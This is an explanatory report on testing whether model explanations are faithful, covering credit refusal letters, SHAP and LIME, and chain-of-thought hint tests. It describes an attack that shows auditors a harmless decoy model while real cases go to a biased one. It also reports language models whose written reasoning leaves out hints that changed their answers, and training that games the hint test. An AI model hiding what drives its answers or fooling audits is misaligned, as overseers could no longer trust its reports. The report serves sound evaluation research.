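The infidelity result depends heavily on which changes the tester makes. If the tester removes only one input at a time, the best attributions are 0 and 0 under model A, where neither removal has any effect, and 1 and 1 under model B, where either removal reverses the decision. Yeh and colleagues proved that under one weighting of the removals, the Shapley values have the lowest possible infidelity. In the loan example, that weighting in effect requires the attributions to add up to exactly 1, the total change in the score. A vendor could therefore report truthfully that its Shapley values scored best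 on infidelity, even though that score might be due more to the choice of test than to the quality of the explanation.

Yeh and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes very slightly. This is close to the robustness that NIST recommends testing. But an explanation that was identical for every applicant would get a perfect score, so a good sensitivity score is of little use unless the tester also measures faithfulness.

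### What the applicant can do with the reason

Under model A, the lender will approve the applicant only if she fixes both problems, while under model B fixing either one is enough. Suppose she relies on the letter, pays down her cards and applies again. The lender would approve her under model B but refuse her again under model A.

Comprehensiveness predicts this outcome because it measures whether removing the stated reason would undo the refusal. Sufficiency measures whether the lender would refuse somebody for that reason alone. That is useful to an examiner who wants to know what the lender treats as disqualifying, but it is a poor guide for an applicant deciding what to fix.

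A letter based on the Shapley values would list both problems under either model, and both reasons would be true, but she could not tell from it which model applied to her. Under model B, she might wait years for the default to drop off her record when paying down a card would have been enough. The letter could still be lawful, because a lender must give reasons but does not have to say how they combine. The attributions omit whether fixing one problem would have changed the decision, which the letter could state in one more sentence.

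### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

In the loan example, the measures disagree about a single explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the measures can also rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. The proof uses a model with four yes-or-no inputs and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The paper compares three sets of attributions, using the two inputs each set ranked highest to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

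| Attributions to inputs 1–4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one measure. The attributions 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly match the effects of removing each input alone, so their infidelity is zero. But inputs 3 and 4 can substitute for each other, much as the two grounds for refusal can in model A. Removing either one barely changes the score, while removing both lowers it by 19. The model is not unusual, since adding an input never lowers its score.

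Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices that every measure makes:

- *Comparison* is the choice of which altered inputs to try. Sufficiency keeps only the stated reasons, while comprehensiveness removes them.
- *Assessment* is the choice of what counts in the explanation's favour. Some measures want the score to fall when the tester changes the important inputs, others accept a change in either direction, and infidelity wants the attributions to predict its size.
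- *Aggregation* is the choice of how to combine the results. Most measures take an average. One takes the correlation between predicted and actual changes, so doubling every attribution would not affect it, although it would affect infidelity.

They rewrote eight published measures in these terms. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because an explanation can only be accurate relative to a definite claim, and a list of reasons alone does not determine which claim is being made. For example, "high card use" may mean that card use was enough for a refusal or that the refusal depended on it. On this view, an auditor should ask which measure fits the explanation's use instead of looking for one correct measure.

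I find this persuasive for the eight measures, but the framework only covers measures that compare a fixed model's scores on original and altered inputs. It excludes tests that retrain the model and tests that examine its internal computation. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition refers to the model's reasoning process, and two models can give the same output for every input while computing it differently. No choice of comparison, assessment and aggregation would distinguish such models.

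### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues tried out their approach on a procedure from industry. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, described how a lender could select the reasons for a refusal letter. They worked at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. The lender groups related inputs into factors, picks an approved profile as a reference, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons. With two factors, the share of the first is:

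E₁ = ½ × { [f(own, own) − f(ref, own)] + [f(own, ref) − f(ref, ref)] }

In each bracket, the first position is card use and the second is the default. "Own" is the applicant's value and "ref" is the reference's value. The lender switches card use to the reference value twice, once with the applicant's default and once without it, and averages the two effects. For a reference with neither problem, the average is 0.5 under both loan models, as before.

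Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on 50,000 simulated customers, using a neural network that refused anyone whose predicted risk of default was above 25%. Their reference used the 75th percentile of each input and had a predicted risk of 1.6%. For an applicant with a predicted risk of 29.4%, the age of the credit history accounted for 59% of the difference in log-odds (the scale of z in the sepsis example) from the reference, and recent credit inquiries accounted for 36%.

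Shanklin and colleagues concluded that the legal setting supports a reference close to the standard for approval. A refusal letter explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, partly to show her where she fell short. The official commentary on Regulation B also lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but the demonstration did not use one. An applicant compared with a profile with a 1.6% risk could receive a reason that applies equally to many people the lender approves.

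The letter's purpose supports this conclusion better than the commentary does, because the commentary also accepts a comparison with all applicants. Using a reference near the threshold also doesn't settle which reason comes first. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of her available revolving credit. Delinquency was the main reason for her lower standing when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but her use of credit was the main reason when she was compared with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers.

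The legal setting gives less guidance on the joint effects of inputs. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use add 4 to the log-odds of default only when they occur together. Delinquency and credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5, respectively. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a letter limited to two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would remove 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the card figure in the applicant's file was a mistake, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

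Ranking factors by the effect of removing each one alone does not always work. Under a rule like model A's, each removal has no effect, so the ranking would credit neither factor. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to rank factors and how to justify the procedure's assessment and aggregation. The lender in their example could avoid the problem by giving all four reasons, the most the commentary considers helpful, but a lender whose model has dozens of factors would still have to choose among them.

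### Baselines and impossible applicants

The *baseline* supplies the values that stand in for removed inputs, as the reference patient does in the sepsis example. The loan example uses an applicant with neither problem as the baseline, but under model B the lender also approves people with only one. If the baseline is someone with high card use and no default, card use does not differ between the two applicants, so its Shapley value is 0 and the default's is 1. If the baseline is someone with a default and low card use, the values reverse. A lender could therefore name either problem as the sole reason and cite a correct calculation against a real approved customer. Under model A the lender does not have this choice, because it approves only people with neither problem.

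*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that real tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point. For instance, a card balance of zero is unusual and gives a model information about the person.

Removing inputs can also create cases that could never occur. Credit utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so a tester who replaces the balance but not the limit or the utilisation produces a record that no applicant could have, as Sudjianto and Burakov point out. The training data contained no such records, so the model's score for them may be close to arbitrary. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows that masking unimportant regions of a medical scan can push a model towards "healthy" while the tumour is still visible. A tester would wrongly conclude that the masked regions had mattered to the diagnosis.

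Nair and colleagues address this by treating closely related inputs as one factor and switching them together. Another of their simulated applicants had a predicted risk of 86%. Three separate measures of overdue debt had shares of 31%, 17% and 29%, so the age of the credit history, at 27%, looked almost as important as any of them. When grouped, the overdue debts accounted for 76%.

Another remedy is to replace a removed input with values that are realistic given the rest of the record. This avoids creating impossible applicants, but it mixes facts about the model with facts about the population. If a model uses only the card balance, and people with more cards tend to have higher balances, the method can attribute part of the model's output to the number of cards. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which this approach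 gave large attributions to completely irrelevant inputs. Naming such an input in a refusal letter would breach Regulation B.

A reader cannot work out any of these choices from the attributions alone. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attributions have no meaning without the assumptions behind them, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions.

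### Impossibility results

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for flexible models, attribution methods that are both complete and linear cannot reliably show how the output would respond to a change in an input. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Many methods have both properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks.

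Completeness causes much of the trouble. Suppose a model's only input is card use, as a percentage of the credit limit, and it gives a risk score of 0.5 at 0%, 0.2 at 30% and 0.5 at 60%. For an applicant at 60%, with a baseline of 0%, a complete method has to give card use an attribution of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Yet using her cards a little less would lower her score. A model that ignored card use and gave everyone 0.5 would produce the same attribution, so she cannot tell from the zero whether card use matters.

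The theorem makes this general, under two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the case in question, and the baseline includes some values outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any specified way near the case and are made of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

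A user then tries to infer from the attributions which of two behaviours the model has near the case, such as a score that rises with card use or one that falls. Let specificity be the worst-case probability of recognising one behaviour correctly, and sensitivity the worst-case probability of recognising the other. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on each, so no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof works by altering the model far from the case, which can give an attribution any value without changing the model's behaviour near the case.

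This is a worst-case result, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients might do better on the models that lenders train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested both methods on neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, and the results were close to random guessing in almost all tests. The theorem does not cover models A and B, whose inputs have only two possible values, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to inputs with more than a few possible values.

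Correlated inputs make attribution difficult even for simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also gives a positive result for attributions to whole groups, which supports the bank's practice of grouping. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when a model's inputs are strongly related, no overall ranking of them can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. This matters to a lender that retrains its model often, but less for a single refusal, where the reasons need to fit only the model that made the decision.

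### What remains possible

The theorem does not apply in several cases. If the model is linear, the standard attribution methods describe it correctly. If the user only cares about extremely small changes, the gradient (the slope of the output at that point) gives the right answer, though applicants seldom have such small changes in mind.

Knowing that a model is simple also makes its explanations more useful. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases, beyond what the prediction already reveals. They proved that SHAP explanations are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree, but become informative if the user also knows that the tree is shallow. Counterfactual explanations, which the EU Court of Justice suggested might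 be enough, are uninformative for smooth functions unless the user knows a limit on how steeply the output can change. A provider could therefore make the same explanation more useful by publishing such a limit with it.

The most direct route is to skip attributions and run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for detecting whether an input matters:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

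Here n is the number of runs, δ is how far the input may move, ε is the smallest effect worth detecting and L is the steepest slope the model can have. If the slope is at most 1, the input moves by up to 5% and the effect is at least 1%, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs examined together, and ten inputs need roughly 20,000 runs for the detection rate to pass 90%. Four runs are enough for the loan models, because only four different applications exist. Those runs would show whether the lender uses model A or model B, and therefore whether the applicant needs to fix one problem or both.

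## Experiments on explanation methods

Nobody can try every combination of inputs to a model with hundreds of them, so researchers test explanation methods indirectly. They change something that a faithful explanation should reflect, such as what the model has learned, and check whether the explanation changes too. These tests use no human judges, so how convincing an explanation sounds doesn't affect the result.

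### Randomising the model

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers makes it useless. A faithful explanation of its outputs should then look very different. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using maps that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They randomised the network layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original.

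The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even after every layer had been randomized. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. When the comparison took account of sign (whether a pixel counted for or against the label), the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible. Somebody checking by eye could have accepted the map as a sound explanation even though the network's weights were random. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model, produced similar pictures.

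Another version of the test trains the network on shuffled labels, so that it memorises wrong answers. In these experiments the network reached more than 95% accuracy on its training images and did no better than guessing on new ones, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. This version also suits models without layers, such as boosted trees. For example, a lender could retrain its model on shuffled repayment records. If the refusal letters then gave the same reasons as before, those reasons could not have come from anything the model had learned about repayment.

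Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A method that chose its reasons at random, using the model's weights as the random seed, would pass because new weights would produce new reasons. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the test the bare minimum for an explanation method. A pass also applies only to the combination of method and model tested. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the same method to several detectors and identified one on which it failed, so a vendor's pass on a different model is weak evidence that the method would pass on the buyer's.

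Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) cite the test in *Position*, their critique of explainability research, as a good example of an experiment that could prove a method wrong.

### Removing inputs and retraining

If an explanation correctly ranks a model's inputs by importance, removing the highest-ranked ones should reduce its accuracy most. But removal also creates unnatural inputs, which can themselves lower accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they blanked out 90% of the pixels in photographs at random, a network's classification accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the blanked photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar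 look of the images rather than from lost information.

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests explanation methods that rank an image's pixels by importance. The tester replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with an average colour, in both the training and the test images, then trains a new network and records its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy gives the method a better score. On three image collections, the gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine explanations of many noisy copies of an image, clearly beat the random ranking.

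ROAR assumes that the retrained network needs the same inputs as the original, which may be false. For example, a lender's model might rely on postcode even though income predicts repayment just as well. A faithful explanation would rank postcode first, but a model retrained without postcode can switch to income and lose no accuracy, so the explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues knew about this weakness and recommended removing inputs in stages, because accuracy should drop sharply once all the interchangeable inputs are gone.

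In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; workshop version 2026), Song, Cha and Seo found a more damaging problem. Blurring explanations before scoring them improved ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 74 of 81 with another, even though blurring uses only the explanation and so cannot add information about the model. The results were similar for ROAD, a later variant designed to remove some of ROAR's distortions.

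The cause seems to be the shape of the removed area. On a collection of bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after removing half the pixels at random, but 28% after removing a random rectangle of the same size. A method can therefore score well by highlighting compact patches, whether or not the model used them, and the 2018 ranking may partly reflect which methods did so. Hooker and colleagues' warning about unnatural inputs still stands, but a good ROAR score does not by itself show that an explanation is faithful.

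### Planting a known cause

With real data, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so a tester can build a model that follows a known rule. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) did this with the COMPAS data, which contain records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. Their model predicted reoffending from race alone. They then applied LIME, which makes many altered copies of a record, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. In the example they printed, LIME correctly attributed the prediction to race, giving it a weight of −0.42 and the other inputs an average weight of zero.

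That was an easy test, because the model's output had a single cause and no interactions. A method that passes it may still fail on a credit model with hundreds of related inputs, as LIME later did. A harder test would use a rule like loan model A's, in which either of two problems leads to refusal. Another would add an input that the model ignores but that is closely correlated with one it uses, and check whether the method attributes the output to the ignored input.

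Planted causes can also expose a bad test. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and ranked the inputs in exactly the wrong order. When they removed the top-ranked inputs without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the inputs and reached the informative ones.

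A related way to test explanations of language models is to act on them. If a method has correctly located a concept inside a model, strengthening or weakening that concept should change the output in a predictable way. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests this kind of steering. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite it, among other studies, as evidence that sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for splitting a network's internal activity into separate concepts, steer models less well than simpler baselines.

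### The attack on LIME and SHAP

After LIME had identified race, Slack and colleagues tried to hide the model's use of it. LIME and SHAP both analyze a model by running it on artificial records, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers trained a detector to tell the two apart, then sent records that looked real to the biased model and the rest to a harmless model, which used a decoy input such as a made-up variable with no connection to race. As a result, the explanation tools mostly analyzed the harmless model's decisions, while real defendants got the biased model's.

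They repeated this on data about crime in US communities and on German credit records, where the biased model used sex. The table gives the results with one decoy.

| Data | LIME: race or sex displaced as top reason | SHAP: race or sex displaced as top reason | SHAP attack: decisions matching the biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
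| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In the attacks on LIME, every decision on the test records matched the biased model's. SHAP was harder to fool because its attributions must add up to a fixed total and tend to spread over several inputs. With two decoys, the attack displaced race in only 67% of COMPAS cases. The attack also needs a good detector. Against LIME, it worked reliably once the detector's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) passed about 0.8.

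In this scenario, the auditor runs the explanation tool and the company supplies only the model. AI Verify works roughly this way, so a chart from it that shows no problem would not rule out a model built like these. A company that produces its own explanations doesn't need a detector, because it can choose a convenient baseline, try several methods and submit the most flattering result, or send letters whose reasons have nothing to do with the model.

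A much simpler check would have caught these models. The biased COMPAS model labelled every African American defendant, and nobody else, as high-risk, so counting its decisions by race would have exposed the bias. Real discrimination is usually less blatant, but an auditor can still compare decisions on real records without depending on artificial ones. This comparison can show that outcomes differ between groups, but it can't explain why they differ.

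*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack and uses the original COMPAS results as its baseline. If a defence still queries the model with recognisably artificial records, the attacker can detect them. Inspecting the model's code is safer because the code must contain the switch, but a vendor that offers access only over the internet can refuse to allow an inspection.

### Stability and disagreement

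LIME draws its altered records at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different reasons. A tester can repeat the explanation and measure how much the reasons change. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, increased the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing noticeably. LIME needed 3,000 altered records for tabular data and about 500 for news text. Some methods instead report their own margin of error. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) proposes checking that this margin widens as the tester randomises the model's weights.

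Repetition removes the noise but not any consistent error. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods after their attributions had settled, and the methods still disagreed. On news text, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no correlation (0.001). The methods disagreed more on the German credit data, which has 20 inputs, than on COMPAS, which has seven.

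Some of this disagreement is harmless. The gradient and gradient-times-input consistently gave different rankings, and the invented sepsis model shows why. One more unit of lactate adds 0.8 to z and one more heartbeat per minute adds 0.03, so the gradient ranks lactate first. Gradient-times-input multiplies each slope by the patient's own value, which gives 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for lactate and 0.03 × 110 = 3.3 for heart rate, so it ranks heart rate first. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures how much z changes per unit of each input, and the second measures how much the patient's value of each input adds to z. Disagreement between methods is therefore a reason to find out what each one measures, and their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

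Practitioners seldom resolve disagreements between explanations by measuring which is more faithful. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate online study, participants chose between conflicting explanations of a COMPAS prediction. They picked SHAP in 67% of the disagreements where it was an option and gradient-times-input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better fitted their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible reasons over odd but true ones. Among 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work, only two or so proposed measuring faithfulness.

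Practice had not improved much by 2026. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 53% had chosen an explanation method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that explanation methods agree about it, with the developer controlling how much disagreement remains. This could help if the resulting model behaves more simply, but it also removes disagreement as a warning sign. A buyer who hears that several methods agree should ask whether the developer trained for agreement.

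### Tests on credit underwriting models

The most relevant experiment for lenders comes from FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies financial technology, and researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested tools from seven companies, and open-source versions of LIME and SHAP, on models trained on real US credit records from 2009 to 2017. Two complex models with 652 inputs predicted default better than two simple models with 44, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.87 against 0.80 and 0.82.

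The first task was to name four reasons for each of 3,000 refusals, where a refusal meant a predicted default risk above 10%. Five companies took part, and the researchers added four open-source versions. Since nobody knew the true reasons, the researchers used two indirect tests:

- *Similar applicants.* They found another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If the model approved that person, something else must have mattered to the refusal.
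- *Changed inputs.* They altered the four inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and recorded whether the risk fell below 10%.

They also ran both tests on randomly chosen inputs. The table gives averages for LIME, for random choice, and for tools that picked the inputs with the largest positive SHAP values.

| Model and test | SHAP (largest positive values) | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
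| Complex: similar applicant approved (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex: approved after changes (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: similar applicant approved | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: approved after changes | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP did far better than LIME, which was barely distinguishable from chance. LIME was competitive on logistic regression, probably because it fits a weighted sum and logistic regression is close to a weighted sum. The companies' tools did no better or worse overall than the free ones. How the tools ranked SHAP values also mattered. Some ranked inputs by the size of their values regardless of sign, which can list something that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. With that ranking, the model approved as many as 24% of the similar applicants.

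The two tests gave very different results for the same SHAP reasons. On the complex models, 96% of applicants with similar values for the four inputs were also refused, yet changing those inputs reversed only 13% of decisions. This resembles loan model A, where a stated reason is enough for a refusal but fixing it does not lead to approval. Blattner and colleagues attribute the gap partly to models that spread small weights over hundreds of inputs, and partly to correlation between inputs. Applicants who match on the four inputs tend to match on related ones too, whereas the second test changes only the four.

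Correlation also makes the 4% figure look better than it should. If a tool identified an input that the model did not use but that closely tracked one it did, most of the similar applicants would still have been refused. The researchers therefore also compared the identified inputs with their closest correlates in the second test. Changing the inputs SHAP identified lowered the risk more than changing their correlates in every case. For LIME, this was true in 56% of cases. This is good evidence that SHAP identified inputs the model used, although it does not show that they were the four most important.

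Good tools still gave different reasons. On the complex models, two tools using the largest positive SHAP values shared only 1.8 of their four reasons on average. Agreement rose when the researchers grouped related inputs, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Differences within such a group would not show in a letter that says "late mortgage payments", which is probably harmless. But the data supplier had masked some input names, so the study could not test how lenders turn a model's inputs into the wording of a letter, a step where they can introduce further errors.

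A second task was to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the complex models, approval often required many changes or unrealistically large ones. In a separate test on fair lending, companies recommended dropping the few inputs that contributed most to racial and other disparities. Dropping them made predictions significantly worse without making the model much fairer. Automated searches for a fairer model worked better, even though they did not start from an explanation.

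The FinRegLab results support SHAP over LIME for complex credit models, but they are not a certification of any product, and the models tested were less refined than those lenders use. The 2026 work on refusal letters by Shanklin and colleagues and by Sudjianto and Burakov qualifies SHAP's lead but does not reverse it. Lenders can still use the FinRegLab study as a template by running both of its tests on their own refusals. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders to validate the accuracy of their explanation methods but did not specify how.

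### Claims that a test could refute

Moshkovitz and colleagues argued at a machine learning conference in July 2026 that researchers keep inventing explanation methods without settling what the methods are for. They had a language model classify 617 papers from leading conferences, and its answers matched their own in 88% of a small sample. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve. About 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, though with tests that can contradict each other.

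Their remedy is a checklist for papers, which a buyer could equally apply to a vendor's claims:

1. *Clear definition.* The goal is precise and not circular.
2. *Falsifiable claims.* Some experiment could show the main claim to be wrong.
3. *Faithfulness.* There is a test that fits the stated goal, and a persuasive picture does not count as one.
4. *Application.* There is a concrete use, not a vague promise to "help trust".
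5. *Evaluation in context.* The intended users have tried the explanations in the intended setting.

A vendor's statement that its tool "makes credit decisions transparent" fails the second item because no result would contradict it. The vendor could make a testable claim instead, for example that improving the named inputs lowers the predicted risk more than improving four random inputs does, for at least 90% of refused applicants.

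Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the reply that quick, imperfect methods can be useful now, without a general theory or guarantee. Their survey offers some support: 44% of respondents said explanation methods had helped significantly, and another 32% said moderately. But they caution that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. They also reject the comparison with deep learning, where practice advanced faster than theory, because deep learning had prediction accuracy as a clear measure of progress.

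The reply is convincing where the user can check the result. A developer who uses SHAP to look for a data error can check whether the error is there, so a misleading explanation wastes an afternoon. A refused applicant can't check the explanation and may spend a year fixing the wrong thing. The lender should therefore bear the burden of proof for refusal letters. It can meet it with evidence about its own model and applicants, which is far easier to obtain than a guarantee that covers every model.

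### A sequence of checks

A tester who has a credit model, its training data and the procedure that writes the letters could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim that the letter makes, for instance that improving a stated reason would lower the applicant's risk.
2. Compare decisions on real records across groups before running any explanation tool, and confirm that this is the model in use.
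3. Explain the same cases several times, increasing the number of samples until the reasons settle.
4. Retrain the model on shuffled outcomes and confirm that the reasons change.
5. Plant known causes, including two that work only in combination and an unused input that tracks a used one.
6. Run both FinRegLab tests on actual refusals, with random and closely correlated inputs for comparison.
7. Compare the finished letters with the reasons that passed, since the lender may lose or distort them when it turns inputs into sentences.

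A bank that can only send queries to a vendor's model has to skip the fourth check, and can do the fifth only on models it builds itself. It also cannot rule out a hidden switch or a change to the model after the test.

Even with full access, the sequence would miss some failures. If 30 of 3,000 letters gave a false reason, the average scores would hardly change, though each of the 30 would be a violation. Planted causes cover only the interactions that the tester thought to plant. When several inputs carry nearly the same information, the tests may not reveal which of them the model relied on, so a letter could still name the wrong one.

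## Testing the reasons that language models give

With a credit model, one program produces the score and a separate procedure works out the reasons, but a language model can write both. Given a loan application, it may recommend refusal and add that the applicant's card use is high. The model produces that reason in the same way as the recommendation, by predicting one fragment of text after another. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings, and people can rate a false reason as highly as a true one, so the reason needs to be tested separately from the recommendation.

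Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so this reasoning can influence the answer. Reasons that a user asks for afterwards cannot have influenced the answer, but they may still describe its causes correctly. Testers check both kinds of text by changing the prompt or the reasoning and observing the effect on the answer.

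### Planting a hint

One test is to add a hint that changes a model's answer, then check whether the model's written reasons mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits this design to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models prompts containing hints such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The hints influenced the answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention the hints.

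Suppose a hospital wants to test an assistant on 400 medical questions, each with four options (the numbers here are invented):

1. It asks every question without a hint and records the answers.
2. It asks again, adding a line such as "The consultant thinks the answer is (B)". The hint always points to a wrong option that the model did not choose the first time.
3. It keeps the cases where the model switched to the hinted option. There are 120.
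4. It counts how many of those responses mention the consultant's opinion as a factor. There are 48.

rate = 48 / 120 = 40%

In the other 72 cases, the reasons may be medically sensible, but they leave out the consultant's opinion, which apparently changed the answer. Questions where the model kept its first answer do not count, because the hint had no visible effect to report.

Models also change their answers at random. If the assistant switched to the two remaining options 20 times in total, about 10 times each, then roughly 10 of the 120 switches to the hinted option were probably random too. Removing them gives 48 / 110, or 44%.

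In 2025, Anthropic ran this test on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek's R1. Claude's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of the relevant cases, and R1's did in 39%. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

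Models acknowledged hints least often when the hints resembled ordinary use. They acknowledged an earlier answer in the same conversation 35.5% of the time and the user's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a hospital's prompts will often contain both kinds of hint.

Even when the reasoning mentions the hint, the user may never see it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* searched for references to the hint in 10,506 cases where it had influenced the answer, treating the reasoning and the final answer separately. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives these results:

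| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A bank that stores only the final answers would therefore record the influence in about a third of cases. Storing the reasoning too would help, but customers of the leading commercial models now see only a summary of it.

### What a hint rate can hide

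The rate depends heavily on the scorer. In a second paper, Young (2026) applied three automatic scoring methods to the same 10,276 responses. A search for set phrases gave 74.4%, the same search combined with a panel of language models gave 82.6%, and a single language model acting as judge gave 69.7%. Some of this difference is a matter of definition. Scorers can reasonably disagree about whether to count a response that mentions the consultant in its last line, after working out the answer independently. A vendor that reports a rate should publish the scoring instructions with it.

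Testers usually plant wrong hints, which may make models look more open about what influenced their answers than they are. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most opinions in a patient's record are presumably right, so if other models behave like R1, a hospital that tests only wrong hints will overestimate how often a model's stated reasons mention a colleague's opinion that influenced its answer.

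Developers can also train models specifically to do well on the test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, point to a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on more general questions. A high rate is good evidence about the kinds of hint tested, but much weaker evidence that the reasons are complete in other respects.

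### The test in current system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic wrote in its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, quote this as evidence of a wider problem, that hint tests depend on a weakness that disappears as models improve. If a model ignores the hint, the tester has nothing to score. The problem is real but easy to overstate, since newer Claude models still follow planted hints, though less often when the hint is wrong.

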